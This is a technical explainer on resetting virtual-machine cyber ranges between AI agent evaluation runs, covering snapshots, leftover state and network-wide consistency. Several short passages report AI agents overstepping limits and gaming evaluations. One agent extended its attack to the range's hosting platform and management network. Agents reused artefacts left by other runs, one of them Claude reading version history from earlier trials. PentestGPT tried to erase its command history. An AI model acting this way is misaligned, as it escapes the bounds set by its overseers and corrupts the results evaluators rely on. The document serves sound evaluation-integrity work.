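# Resetting multi-host cyber ranges between AI agent runs, and the state that survives a reset

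## What a reset has to restore

A cyber range is a self-contained network of machines that people attack or defend for training, testing or research. Evaluators now use ranges to measure how far an AI agent can carry an intrusion without human help. The agent is a language model connected to software that executes the model's commands and returns the results, so the model can work through a long task step by step. A run is one attempt by one agent at the range's task, from the start state until the agent stops. Each run leaves the machines altered, with new files, changed passwords or stopped services. Before the next run, someone has to return the range to a known state, called the baseline. A reset is any procedure meant to do that.

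Cyber ranges hold much more state than earlier tests. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent only has to find a hidden string on a vulnerable server. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes such challenges as at best a handful of containers on a flat network, where every container can reach every other. A container is a packaged program that shares the core of its host's operating system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wanted ranges with several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and clues on one machine that matter on another. Its range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 hosts, which the agent must attack in 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly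 20 hours.

Most of these hosts are virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, each with its own disk, memory, processor and network card. A program called the hypervisor creates them on a physical server and divides the hardware among them. The operating system inside a virtual machine is called its guest. Since the whole machine exists as data, the hypervisor can copy, pause or delete it, and most resets depend on this. According to Ghanem, AISI runs a hypervisor on its own physical servers and nests the range's machines inside it. Other builders don't use virtual machines. The 1,148 range instances in *RangeFactory* (2026), for example, consist of containers.

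### Why evaluators repeat runs

A language model given the same task twice will seldom write the same commands, so a single run is weak evidence of what an agent can do. Evaluators therefore repeat the run and report a rate. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts, and ran five trials of up to 75 minutes in each environment. They counted an environment as a success if the attacking system captured at least one critical asset, such as a key host or database, in any of the five trials. They separately reported the number of successful trials out of five as reliability. Their own system, in which a language model plans and conventional programs carry out the plan, succeeded in 37 of the 40 environments, and in all five trials in 28 of them.

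AISI now usually gives each model ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of 32 steps. Several older models in the same comparison had only five full-length runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

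The counts stay small because runs are expensive and slow. Singer and colleagues estimated that trying every combination of system, model and environment available to them could cost $270,000 and take 937 days. With so few runs, each one has a large effect on the results. The two versions of Mythos Preview differ by three runs on The Last Ones.

A success rate over such runs assumes that each one started from the same state. Singer and colleagues call their trials of existing attack systems independent, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also calls five earlier runs on The Last Ones independent. To call runs independent is partly to claim that the reset between them worked. If progress survived from one MHBench trial to the next, five 75-minute attempts would be closer to one attempt of more than six hours, which is an easier test.

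Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, define cross-unit separation as the condition that one run cannot change another run's relevant starting conditions or outcome. Without it, an evaluator can model the connection between runs or count the connected runs as one larger unit, but cannot treat them as separate trials. In practice, according to the checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), builders should fully clear old data and state before a new task starts. Of ten public evaluation protocols that Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed, eight specified what they reset or deliberately kept, but only three gave explicit evidence for scoring runs separately. The sample was hand-picked and one person coded it, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

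### Three kinds of reset

A revert returns a virtual machine to a snapshot, which is a stored copy of its disk, and sometimes its memory, at one moment. In Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, operators can take a snapshot of a network once it is running, or after adjusting it by hand, and restore the network to that state at any time (*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, 2026).

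A rebuild destroys the machines and creates them again from a golden image or from infrastructure as code. A golden image is a prepared disk image from which the hypervisor can create any number of identical machines. Infrastructure as code consists of files that describe machines, networks and settings so that software can build them automatically. Many ranges use both. MHBench is infrastructure as code, written in Python and the configuration tool Ansible, and it sets up its networks on the cloud platform OpenStack.

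In-place cleanup leaves the machines running and tries to undo the run's changes with a script that deletes files, restores settings and restarts services. The script can only undo changes that its author foresaw or that the evaluation software recorded.

### An example network and its six layers of state

The example throughout is a small network of six virtual machines: an attacker machine that the agent works from, a web server, a file server, a workstation and two domain controllers. A domain controller is a Windows server that holds a network's accounts and checks its logons. Each of the two keeps a copy of the accounts and sends its changes to the other. A firewall, which runs in the hypervisor's networking software rather than on its own virtual machine, lets the attacker machine reach only the web server. The agent's task is to fetch a document from the file server. An old configuration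 file on the web server contains the password of a backup account that can read the document.

Suppose that the agent succeeds, and that on the way it changes something in every layer of the range.

The guest disk holds files, installed programs, local accounts, logs and settings. The agent gets in through the web server and leaves a script in the server's upload folder. Guest memory holds what exists only while a machine is running, such as processes, open connections and logon sessions. On the workstation, the agent leaves a session open under the user's name. Most people mean these two layers when they talk about the state of a computer. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, also defines a machine's starting state this way, as files, installed software, configuration and running processes.

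The layer below the guest is the virtual hardware. It includes the clock, the number of processors, the amount of memory, the network card's address and the VM-Generation ID, a number that the hypervisor shows to a virtual machine and changes when it reverts or clones that machine. In the example, the agent sets the file server's clock back two hours, but the protocol behind Windows domain logons tolerates a difference of only five minutes by default. An agent can rarely alter the rest of the hardware, but it matters too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, so a range that has less memory after a reset is a somewhat different test.

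A reset also has to restore switches, routers and firewalls, including their rules and the tables they build up as traffic passes. For example, an agent's scanning can trigger the firewall's automatic blocking, which puts the attacker machine's address on a block list.

Hosts share services such as accounts, name lookup, mail and databases. The data for these services is stored on guest disks, but restoring individual disks may not be enough, because a shared service works only while several machines hold matching data. For example, if the agent changes the backup account's password on one domain controller, that controller copies the change to the other. Restoring only one of them then leaves it with the old password while the other still has the new one.

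The outermost layer is the evaluation software and the agent's own machine. The software starts the run, passes commands along, keeps the transcript and counts the steps. In the example, the software has recorded that the run reached the file server, and the agent has saved notes on the attacker machine containing a map of the network and the new password. Attacking systems do interfere with their own machines. Singer and colleagues often found PentestGPT, a tool that suggests commands to a human operator, trying to delete the command history on the attacker's host. Agents can also attack systems beyond the intended targets. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), one extended its attack to the platform that hosted the range and to its management network.

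The table shows how far each kind of reset reaches into these layers.

| Layer | Revert | Rebuild | In-place cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest disk | Returns every disk that the snapshot covers | Replaces the disk with a fresh one | Undoes the changes that the script lists |
| Guest memory | Returns it if the snapshot includes memory; otherwise the machine boots afresh | The machine boots afresh | Ends listed processes and sessions; a reboot clears the others |
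| Virtual hardware and clock | Returns most stored settings; the clock may need correcting | Creates new virtual hardware, often with new identifiers | Leaves the hardware alone; can correct the clock |
| Network devices and rules | Returns only devices that are virtual machines with snapshots of their own | Recreates only the devices and rules in the code | Undoes only the listed rules |
| Services shared between hosts | Returns each host's copy; the copies agree only if the snapshots match | Sets the services up again, often with new keys and identifiers | Reverses listed entries through the running service |
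| Evaluation software and the agent's machine | Returns the agent's machine if the operator includes it; leaves the software alone | Replaces the agent's machine if the code covers it; leaves the software alone | Removes listed files and records |

Reverting all six virtual machines in the example would remove the script, the session and the notes. The firewall's block list and the record in the evaluation software would remain. Both are outside state, meaning state that affects a run but lies outside the machines that the operator is resetting. If the agent has internet access, outside state also includes anything it has posted or registered online.

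### Residue and state leakage

Residue is any change a run makes that survives the reset. State leakage occurs when a run's starting state, and so perhaps its result, depends on what earlier runs did. Much residue doesn't affect results. For example, a few extra lines in a log slightly change the next run's starting state, but an agent that never opens the log will do the same as before. Other residue raises or lowers the score.

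Leakage helps the next run when the leftover state includes work already done. The agent's notes would help, and so would the script on the web server, because a second agent that found it could skip the break-in. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in the company's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the version history from previous trials. In July 2026, agents in a cyber evaluation found and used accounts and artefacts that another agent had left on a public website, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

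Leakage hinders the next run when the residue blocks a path that was open at the baseline. In the example, the block list cuts the attacker machine off from the web server before the second agent acts. Anthropic lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as causes of failures that affect several trials at once and are unrelated to the agent.

Unfinished work left by one agent can hinder the next, even when it is partly right. Li and colleagues took machine states that earlier agents had submitted as complete although hidden tests still failed, and gave them to five frontier agents with only the original request. On Terminal-Bench, success rates were 20.6 to 34.9 percentage points lower than from a clean start. The agents tended to accept the inherited work instead of checking it against the request. These were general computing tasks, and the researchers chose only states from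 failed attempts, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how random residue would affect an intrusion score.

The same residue can also either help or hinder the next agent, depending on what else survives. If the backup account's changed password and the agent's notes both survive, the next agent can read the new password in the notes and go straight to the file server. If the operator resets the attacker machine but not the domain controllers, the notes are gone but the account keeps its new password, so the password in the old configuration file no longer works and the intended route is closed.

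Casheekar and Tangirala isolated the mechanism by replaying fixed actions without a model. The first run scheduled a change to a service, and the second succeeded only if the service still held the value set for that second run. When the runs shared the service, the first changed the second's result in 150 of 200 pairs. These were all the pairs in which the change took effect after a delay. The number fell to 0 of 200 with a verified reset, which waited until the pending change could no longer happen, then restored the value and checked it. The counts show that the effect exists and that this reset removes it, but not how common the effect is in working evaluations, because the researchers built the delays and the sharing into the design.

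Leakage that hinders the next run is harder to notice than leakage that helps it, because a failure on a damaged range looks much like a failure by a weak agent. Evaluators can tell the two apart by running a reference attack, a scripted solution known to work on the baseline. If the script fails on the current range, the range is at fault.

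## How virtual machine snapshots work and what they leave out

During a run, the hypervisor leaves the virtual machine's original disk unchanged and records every write in a separate file. Discarding that file undoes all the changes, so an operator can revert the machine without knowing what the agent changed. Any state that the hypervisor doesn't store as part of the machine stays as the run left it.

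The main hypervisors handle snapshots in much the same way. QEMU is an open-source program that emulates a computer's hardware, and Proxmox VE is a management platform built on it. VMware sells vSphere, whose hypervisor is ESXi. Broadcom bought VMware in 2023 and now publishes much of its support documentation. Microsoft calls snapshots "checkpoints" in its hypervisor, Hyper-V.

### Copy-on-write

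QEMU's own disk format, qcow2, divides the virtual disk into fixed-size blocks called clusters, according to QEMU's *Qcow2 Image File Format*. A qcow2 file doesn't have to contain every cluster. Its header can name a second file, the backing file, and QEMU reads any missing clusters from there.

*A Practical Look at QEMU and libvirt Block Layer Primitives* (Chamarthy, 2017) describes how QEMU takes a snapshot while the guest keeps running. The existing disk becomes a read-only backing file, and QEMU creates an empty qcow2 file, the overlay, which receives all later writes.

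Suppose the web server in the example network has a disk of four clusters. The agent reads the old configuration file, leaves its script in the upload folder, and scans the server, which adds several hundred lines to the log.

| Cluster | Base disk | Overlay after the run | Guest reads after the run | Guest reads after the revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operating system | Nothing | Operating system | Operating system |
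| 2 | Configuration file | Nothing | Configuration file | Configuration file |
| 3 | Log with 200 lines | Log with 950 lines | Log with 950 lines | Log with 200 lines |
| 4 | Empty | Agent's script | Agent's script | Empty |

Reading cluster 2 doesn't change it, so it exists only on the base disk. When the guest adds lines to the log, it changes only part of cluster 3, so QEMU copies the rest of that cluster into the overlay and adds the new lines there. This is why the method is called copy-on-write. If the agent deletes the configuration file, the guest's file system records the deletion by writing to its index. That write also goes to the overlay, so the base disk still holds the file.

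To revert, the operator shuts the machine down, deletes the overlay and creates an empty one on the same base. QEMU's *Disk Images* also describes an option that does this automatically by treating every disk as read-only and sending the writes to a temporary file.

A qcow2 file can also hold several snapshots without a separate overlay. QEMU counts the references to each cluster, and if a cluster has two or more references, QEMU copies it before writing to it. To load a snapshot, QEMU switches to the table that lists that snapshot's clusters.

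Several machines can share one base disk if each has its own overlay and nothing writes to the base. This lets an evaluator run copies of a range in parallel. *Aquifer* (2026), a study of memory snapshots for very small virtual machines, states that a shared memory snapshot must also stay unchanged so that every machine starts from an identical state.

Some routine commands break this rule. QEMU's commit command writes the overlay's contents back to the base. In Hyper-V, deleting a checkpoint merges the overlay into the disk below it, according to Microsoft's *Using checkpoints to revert virtual machines to a previous state*. An operator who deletes the baseline checkpoint after a run, instead of applying it, keeps the agent's changes and loses the baseline.

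Overlays can also pile up. vSphere allows up to 32 snapshots in a branch, but VMware warns that a machine slows down as its snapshots get older, as the chain gets longer, and as more data changes. An evaluator who took a new snapshot before each run would therefore give later agents slower machines. Reverting to the same baseline every time avoids this. Some storage systems, such as ZFS, can only roll back to the latest snapshot, according to a July 2026 draft of Proxmox's manual. On ZFS, an operator who takes a later snapshot has to remove it before reverting to the baseline.

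### Snapshots with and without memory

A disk-only snapshot contains files but no running programs. A memory snapshot also includes the machine's memory and the state of its processor and virtual devices, so the machine can resume from the moment of the snapshot.

Microsoft shows the difference between standard and production checkpoints with an exercise in Notepad. The user types a sentence, leaves the program open, and takes a standard checkpoint, which includes memory. The user then closes and deletes the file and applies the checkpoint. The machine comes back with Notepad open and the file loaded. Next, the user saves the file and takes a production checkpoint, which leaves memory out. After the user applies this checkpoint, the machine is off. Once it boots, the file is there but Notepad is closed.

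Snapshots often save only the disk by default. Hyper-V makes production checkpoints, which leave out memory, unless someone changes the setting. Microsoft's *Choose between standard or production checkpoints in Hyper-V* describes standard checkpoints, which include memory, as intended for development and testing. Ansible's *community.proxmox.proxmox_snap module*, which automates Proxmox snapshots, also leaves out memory unless the operator asks for it.

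The choice between a memory snapshot and a disk-only snapshot can change the test. Suppose the intended attack goes through the session of a user who is logged on to the workstation at the baseline. A memory snapshot restores that session, but after a disk-only revert the attack can't work until a script or an automatic logon recreates the session. Services also need time to start after a disk-only revert, so an agent that begins too early may find the web server down and spend its first steps on a fault that disappears a minute later.

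A guest resumed from a memory snapshot still has its old network connections in memory, although the computers at the other end may have closed them long ago. VMware therefore recommends taking a snapshot when no program on the machine is communicating with other computers, which is hard to arrange on a domain controller or a busy file server. The clock may also be wrong when the guest resumes.

The main advantage of memory snapshots is speed, since the machine doesn't have to boot. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that Firecracker, Amazon's hypervisor for very small virtual machines, can restore a snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds. Booting a minimal Linux system in Firecracker takes about 200 milliseconds. In *A Generic Checkpoint-Restart Mechanism for Virtual Machines*, Garg, Sodha and Cooperman (2012) saved and restarted virtual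 machines in 0.2 seconds, using fast memory loading and a file system that stores only the changes to a disk.

Neither figure is a good estimate for a range, because Firecracker's machines run short cloud programs and neither team timed a network of Windows servers. Restore time also depends on the amount of memory. If the hypervisor reads all of it before the guest continues, a machine with 16 gigabytes needs eight seconds at 2 gigabytes a second, and 20 such machines on one physical server have to share its storage bandwidth. Some systems avoid most of this wait by loading memory only when the guest uses it. FaaSnap, which *Aquifer* discusses, applies copy-on-write to memory by mapping the snapshot file as read-only data and giving the guest a private copy of a page when the guest writes to it.

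### Crash consistency and application consistency

A running machine has some data in memory that it hasn't yet written to disk, and a database may have written only half of a change. If the hypervisor copies only the disk, the snapshot is crash-consistent, meaning it is like the disk of a computer that has just lost power. Modern file systems and databases can usually repair themselves from this state, but they may lose the latest changes.

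An application-consistent snapshot avoids the repair because programs finish their writes first. In a Windows guest, Hyper-V's production checkpoints use the Volume Shadow Copy Service, which signals programs to put their files in a consistent state and then briefly pauses new writes.

Production checkpoints give Linux guests a weaker guarantee than they give Windows guests. Goyal, an engineer on Microsoft's Virtual Machine Manager team, writes that Linux guests flush the file system's buffers, which makes the file system consistent. A database on that file system may still be in the middle of a change. *Online Backup*, from the backup company Veeam, uses the stronger term "application-consistent" for production checkpoints of both Windows and Linux guests. That label isn't a reliable guide for someone building a Linux database server for a range.

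A crash-consistent baseline can work, since every revert returns to the same disk and the guest makes the same kind of repair before every run. But the repair may sometimes take longer or end differently, so that runs start from slightly different states. The operator can avoid this by shutting the machine down properly before taking the snapshot, because a machine that is switched off has no unfinished writes. Companies can rarely do this with a working server, but a range has no users to disturb.

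A memory snapshot can capture the disk in the middle of a write, because the saved memory holds the missing data and the guest finishes the write when it resumes. This depends on the hypervisor saving memory and disks at the same moment. Veeam's *Latest updates on Hyper-V 2016 production checkpoints* calls backups made with standard checkpoints crash-consistent, which is true only of the disk without the saved memory.

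Ebner (2026), in patches sent to the Proxmox developers' mailing list in July, reported that when a snapshot included memory, Proxmox let the machine resume before taking the disk snapshots. The guest could therefore write to its disks after its memory had been saved. If the machine was later restored from that snapshot, its memory would be slightly older than its disks, and a file system relying on that memory could overwrite newer data. The patches keep the machine paused until the disk snapshots exist. According to the accompanying manual text, when a machine has several disks, Proxmox pauses the virtual processors and completes all outstanding writes so that the disks are consistent with each other.

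### What a revert misses on a single machine

According to Proxmox's *Live Snapshots*, a rollback restores the machine's memory, settings and all its virtual disks. VMware lists similar contents, with memory optional. Some machines have state that neither list includes, and operators sometimes configure the hypervisor to exclude a disk from snapshots.

The skipped disk is the most dangerous case, because the revert can appear to succeed. In vSphere, an operator can set a disk to independent mode, for example to protect a database's transaction log from rollbacks. Broadcom's *Reverting a Memory Snapshot Fails with Resuming virtual disk failed error* explains that such a disk has no overlay, so the guest continues to write to it directly. Reverting to a memory snapshot then fails with an error because the disk has changed. Reverting to a disk-only snapshot succeeds, but the independent disk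 keeps everything the run wrote to it.

In the example network, the builder might have put the file server's documents on a second, independent disk. An agent copies the target document and then deletes it. The operator reverts the file server, vSphere reports success, and the server boots normally, but the revert does not restore the independent disk. The document is still missing, so the next agent can take every step of the attack correctly and fail to retrieve it.

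vSphere makes it difficult to combine memory snapshots with independent disks in the first place. Broadcom's *Snapshot with memory fails with the error* describes how it refuses to take the snapshot. Since ESXi 7.0 Update 3l, operators can take one to analyse the guest's behaviour, but VMware doesn't support restoring it. An operator who meets one of these errors may well switch to disk-only snapshots, because Broadcom itself recommends them when the disk has to stay independent. That gets rid of the error, but the disk still isn't part of the reset.

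Passed-through devices are physical devices, such as graphics or network cards, that a virtual machine controls directly. The hypervisor can't freeze or copy their internal state. ESXi 8 therefore refuses to snapshot a machine that has one, according to Broadcom, so the operator finds out before the first run. VMware also doesn't support snapshots of machines that share a disk controller with other machines, as the members of some server clusters do.

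According to the QEMU 6.1 manual, QEMU snapshots can't cope with removable devices inserted or removed after the snapshot is taken. A few virtual devices, USB devices in particular, also don't save or restore their state properly.

A snapshot leaves out network storage because the hypervisor handles it only as traffic. A guest can mount a shared folder from another computer, or use the iSCSI protocol to treat a remote disk as a local one. BDRSuite, a backup product, skips network shares because they don't appear in the virtual machine's configuration, and a revert has the same limitation. If the web server in the example mounts a folder from the file server, reverting the web server leaves the folder's contents unchanged. The contents go back only if the operator also reverts the file server, and a folder on storage outside the range never goes back. Container snapshots can have a similar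 gap. Ansible's Proxmox module has an option that disconnects a container's mount points while it takes the snapshot, which leaves out the data on them.

The last gap is the firmware, the software that starts the machine before the operating system loads. Modern firmware, known as UEFI, stores settings such as the boot order in a small flash memory, which QEMU emulates with a separate file. In an old report in Red Hat's bug tracker, QEMU gave an error when asked to snapshot a Windows server because this flash device was writable and didn't support snapshots, though newer versions may behave differently. An operator who avoids the error by making overlays only for the disks must also restore a clean copy of the firmware file after each run. Otherwise, if an agent with full control of the guest changes the boot order, the change survives the revert.

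### Repeated randomness

Computers need random numbers for encryption keys, session tokens and identifiers. Most programs get them from a generator, which calculates a long sequence from an unpredictable starting value called the seed. The calculation is deterministic, so the same internal state always produces the same sequence. Operating systems keep changing the state by mixing in unpredictable data, such as the timing of keystrokes and network packets.

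A memory snapshot contains the state of the random number generator, so a machine resumed twice from one snapshot can produce the same "random" numbers both times until the generator receives new entropy. Garfinkel and Rosenblum described this hazard in *When Virtual is Harder than Real* (2005). In their simplest case, a program chooses a random number, someone rolls the machine back to a point just after the choice, and the program uses the number a second time.

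Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that this happened in widely used software. They opened a web browser in a virtual machine, took a memory snapshot, and resumed from it twice, visiting a different secure server each time. At the start of each visit, the browser chooses a secret number from which both sides calculate their encryption keys. Firefox sent the same secret to both servers in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux, unless the user first moved the mouse enough to add new randomness. Chrome on Linux also repeated the secret if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot.

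The researchers also tested the Apache web server, which added the time, its process number and some memory contents to its random number generator before each connection. After a revert, all three could be the same again. They resumed a server five times from one snapshot and compared the ten possible pairs of resumptions. On VirtualBox, all ten pairs repeated the random value that the server used to sign its messages, and anyone who sees two signatures made with the same value can calculate the server's private key. The guest synchronized its clock, but the server began answering requests before the clock was corrected. On VMware with synchronized clocks, no pairs repeated the value when the physical host stayed on between trials, and three of the ten did when the host restarted before each trial.

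This software is from 2010 or earlier, so the rates no longer describe current systems. Ristenpart and Yilek also tested only memory snapshots. They did not expect the failures with disk-only snapshots, because a machine rebuilds its generator's state when it boots.

Operating systems' random number generators can also repeat their output after a snapshot is restored. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found cases in which the Linux kernel's generator produced exactly the same bits each time the machine resumed. The project's website, *Not-So-Random Numbers*, reports repeats from all three Windows 7 interfaces it names, for programs that had started before the snapshot.

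Repeated random values matter most in a range when something from an earlier run survives the reset. Suppose an administrator's program logs on to the web server shortly after the start of each run, and the server gives it a random session token. The first agent captures the token and writes it in its notes. If the server issues the same token in the second run and the notes are still on the attacker machine, the second agent can use the token without carrying out an attack. Garfinkel and Rosenblum point out that a rollback doesn't erase what an attacker has already learned. Their example is one-time passwords, which a machine will accept again after a rollback because it no longer has a record of their use.

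Repetition also affects what a set of runs measures. A range might include a program that simulates a user opening mail at random intervals. If the program seeded its random number generator before the snapshot, the intervals may be the same in every run. Ten runs would then measure how the agent's choices vary against one pattern of user activity. An evaluator may prefer this because the runs are easier to compare, but the result may not hold for other patterns. Restoring the snapshot doesn't make the agent's own choices repeat as long as its language model runs on servers outside the range.

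Copies started in parallel from the same memory snapshot can end up with identical identifiers. Brooker and colleagues point out that duplicate request identifiers make logs confusing, and that some services treat two requests with the same identifier as one. If several copies of a range report to a shared logging service, records from different runs could get mixed up.

Current operating systems deal with part of the problem. Windows' cryptographic functions check the VM-Generation ID, a number that the hypervisor changes after a revert, to avoid repeating values. Since version 5.18 (2022), the Linux kernel has reseeded its random number generator when this number changes. Both depend on the hypervisor providing the number, and QEMU does so only if the operator adds the device for it.

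Many programs have their own random number generators, which they seed only once, from the operating system at startup, so new randomness in the kernel doesn't reach them. Brooker and colleagues proposed two Linux interfaces for this. One erases chosen parts of memory before a snapshot, so the program has to get a new seed. The other notifies programs that the machine has resumed from a snapshot. Neither helps with a value that a program created before the snapshot and uses afterwards, such as a token already in memory. A range operator can take the memory snapshot before starting the services that create such values, or restart those services after each revert.

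## Restoring a whole network to the same moment

A snapshot covers only one machine. If the operator takes snapshots one after another while the range is running, the machines keep exchanging messages in between, and the snapshots together may record a network state that could never have occurred.

Suppose the web server in the example network numbers customers' forms and passes them to the file server. The operator takes a snapshot of the web server at 10:00:00, when the last form it sent was form 40. At 10:00:05 the web server sends form 41, and the file server stores it. The operator takes a snapshot of the file server at 10:00:10. After a revert to these two snapshots, the file server has form 41, but the web server is back in its state from before it sent that form. The web server will number the next form 41 too, and the file server may reject it as a duplicate.

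Every run starts from the same faulty pair of snapshots, so this fault doesn't carry anything over between runs, but it can still block an intended route for every agent.

### Consistent cuts

A cut picks one moment in each machine's history, in this case the moment of its snapshot. The cut is consistent if every message received before the receiver's snapshot was sent before the sender's snapshot. Suppose the web server sent *n* messages to the file server before its own snapshot, and the file server received *m* messages from the web server before its snapshot. A consistent cut needs *n* ≥ *m*, and messages *m* + 1 to *n* are in transit. In the example, *n* is 40 and *m* is 41, so the cut is inconsistent.

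Reversing the order of the snapshots doesn't help. If the operator takes the file server's snapshot at 10:00:00 and the web server's at 10:00:10, then after a restore the web server has sent form 41 but the file server doesn't have it. TCP, the protocol behind most network connections, resends data until the receiver acknowledges it, so a form still in transit would be resent. But the file server acknowledged form 41 at 10:00:05, so the restored web server has an acknowledgement that the restored file server hasn't sent yet. The form is lost because the web server won't send it again.

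### The marker algorithm

Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), showed how to record a consistent state without stopping the system. Their system consists of processes, which can be programs or whole machines, and one-way channels between them. The method has three rules:

1. Any process can begin. It records its own state and then sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
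2. A process that receives a marker and hasn't yet recorded its state does so at once. It records the channel that delivered the marker as empty, and sends markers along its own outgoing channels.
3. If the process has already recorded its state, it records the channel's contents as the messages that arrived on it after that recording and before the marker.

In the example, the web server records its state after form 40, sends a marker, and then sends form 41. The channel delivers messages in order, so the marker reaches the file server before form 41 does. The file server has to record its state before it accepts form 41, so *m* can't exceed 40.

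Chandy and Lamport prove that the network could have been in the recorded state, though it may never have been in that state at any single instant. They swap neighbouring events on different processes until all the events that happened before their own process recorded its state come before all the events that happened after. The reordered history is also possible, starts and ends in the same states as the real one, and passes through the recorded state. This is enough for a range, since a run can start from any possible state.

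Ordinary range software doesn't run the algorithm. Windows and standard server programs have no code for handling markers, and the proof assumes channels that never lose or reorder messages, while real networks do both. The usual tools repeat a single-machine snapshot for each machine. Ludus, a program for building ranges on Proxmox, has a command that takes snapshots of every virtual machine, including memory by default, according to Ludus' *Snapshots*. The documentation describes no coordination between these snapshots. A VMware example similarly takes snapshots of a group of machines and then reverts them in a loop.

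The virtual switches that connect the machines can coordinate the snapshots instead. *VNsnap* (Kangarlou, Eugster and Xu, 2008) used a related algorithm and left the guests unmodified. While the snapshots were in progress, the switches dropped any packet from a machine that had finished its snapshot to one that hadn't, and TCP later resent the data. The paper also covers a connection that is only half set up, which is open in the client's snapshot but still waiting for the client's last confirmation in the server's. After the restore, the server repeats its request and the client confirms again.

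Dropped packets slow TCP down, and the delay grows when machines finish their snapshots at different times. In a file-sharing test with the Xen hypervisor's standard snapshot function, some machines finished up to 10 seconds after others, and each machine lost 15 to 25 seconds of activity. In another test, a 16-machine cluster lost an average of 3.8 seconds with a faster method that first copied memory to memory.

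An operator preparing a range's baseline rarely needs any of this, because they can stop the whole network for as long as necessary before the first run.

### Freezing a whole network during an experiment

Live snapshots matter more in the middle of a run, for example if an evaluator wants to start several agents from the same half-finished attack. Pausing the machines to take the snapshot must not affect what they do next. Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a system that meets this requirement for Emulab, the University of Utah's public testbed for network experiments, and described it in *Transparent Checkpoints of Closed Distributed Systems in Emulab* (2009).

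Emulab's checkpointing software first synchronizes the machines' clocks over a separate control network, to within about 0.2 milliseconds in good conditions. It then tells every machine to save its state at the same future time. At that time, a layer inside each guest's operating system, called the "temporal firewall", stops the programs and the clock, while the few processes needed for saving continue outside it. Emulab imitates slow links by routing packets through machines called delay nodes, which hold them back. The software also saves the contents of the delay nodes, which captures most of the packets in transit. No machine resumes until all have finished saving.

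Burtsev and colleagues took a snapshot every five seconds and measured the disturbance from inside the guests.

| Test | Normal behaviour | Around a snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Loop that takes 20 ms per pass | 97% of passes within 0.028 ms | Error of up to 0.08 ms |
| Calculation that takes 236.6 ms | 90% of passes within 9 ms | Within 27 ms |
| Gap between packets on a 1-gigabit link | 0.018 ms on average | 5.8 ms at the first snapshot, 0.3 to 0.8 ms at the next three |

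The packet gaps didn't cause TCP to resend anything. Copy-on-write storage slowed sequential writes by 17% on a new disk, but by no more than 2% once the disk had been in use for a while.

These disturbances are small for an agent that takes seconds to choose a command. But the guests had only 256 megabytes of memory, and the method required changes to their Linux kernel that a range operator can't make to Windows. No comparable test covers a modern Windows network.

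### Three practical methods

Most operators have to choose between the following methods.

| Method | Is the cut consistent? | What the revert returns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut everything down, then take the snapshots | Yes | Disks | Every machine has to boot before each run |
| Pause everything, then take the snapshots with memory | Yes, if no machine resumes early | Disks and memory | Packets in transit are lost, and clocks are old |
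| Take live snapshots in sequence | Only by luck | Disks, and memory if included | Machines can disagree about past messages |

Shutting down the machines is the simplest method, and Xelon, a cloud provider, recommends it even when taking a snapshot of a single machine. All the machines must be off before the operator takes the first snapshot and must stay off until the last snapshot is complete.

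The machines don't have to pause at the same instant, as long as they all stay paused until every snapshot is complete. Snapshots are inconsistent with each other when one machine sends a message after its own snapshot and another receives it before its own. A paused machine can't send anything, so this can't happen. If the web server pauses two seconds before the file server, packets sent to it in those two seconds may be lost, but TCP will resend them after the revert. If the hypervisor instead resumes each machine as soon as its own snapshot is complete, the snapshots can be inconsistent.

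Instructions from OpenStack (2016) for a test cloud of 14 machines use a loop to take a live snapshot of each machine in turn. The "atomic" option it uses applies to only one machine at a time. A second loop reverts each machine and starts it before moving on to the next.

Reverting and starting the machines one at a time would be a problem in a range even if the snapshots were perfect. Suppose the agent has left a program on the web server that keeps trying to log on to the workstation. If the operator reverts the workstation first and starts it immediately, the program can get in again before the operator reverts the web server. The workstation then begins the next run already compromised. The operator can avoid this by stopping every machine before reverting any of them.

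In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) train a program to defend a network of eight Linux machines on OpenStack. They run eight copies of the network in parallel, each with its own networks, addresses and access rules, so an operator can snapshot, reset or delete one copy without affecting the others. A reset restores all eight machines together from snapshots. It takes 35 to 90 seconds, which adds roughly 7% to 18% to a run of about eight minutes.

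Du and Kiekintveld describe these operations as atomic within a copy, which prevents a mix of reset and unreset machines. They don't mention pausing the machines together for the original snapshots, so the baseline may not be a consistent cut.

### Start order and readiness

After a disk-only revert, the order in which the machines start also matters. In the example, the domain controllers should start first, because the other Windows machines need them for logons and name lookup. The file server follows, then the web server and the workstations. The attacker machine starts last, so that the agent can't act on a half-started network.

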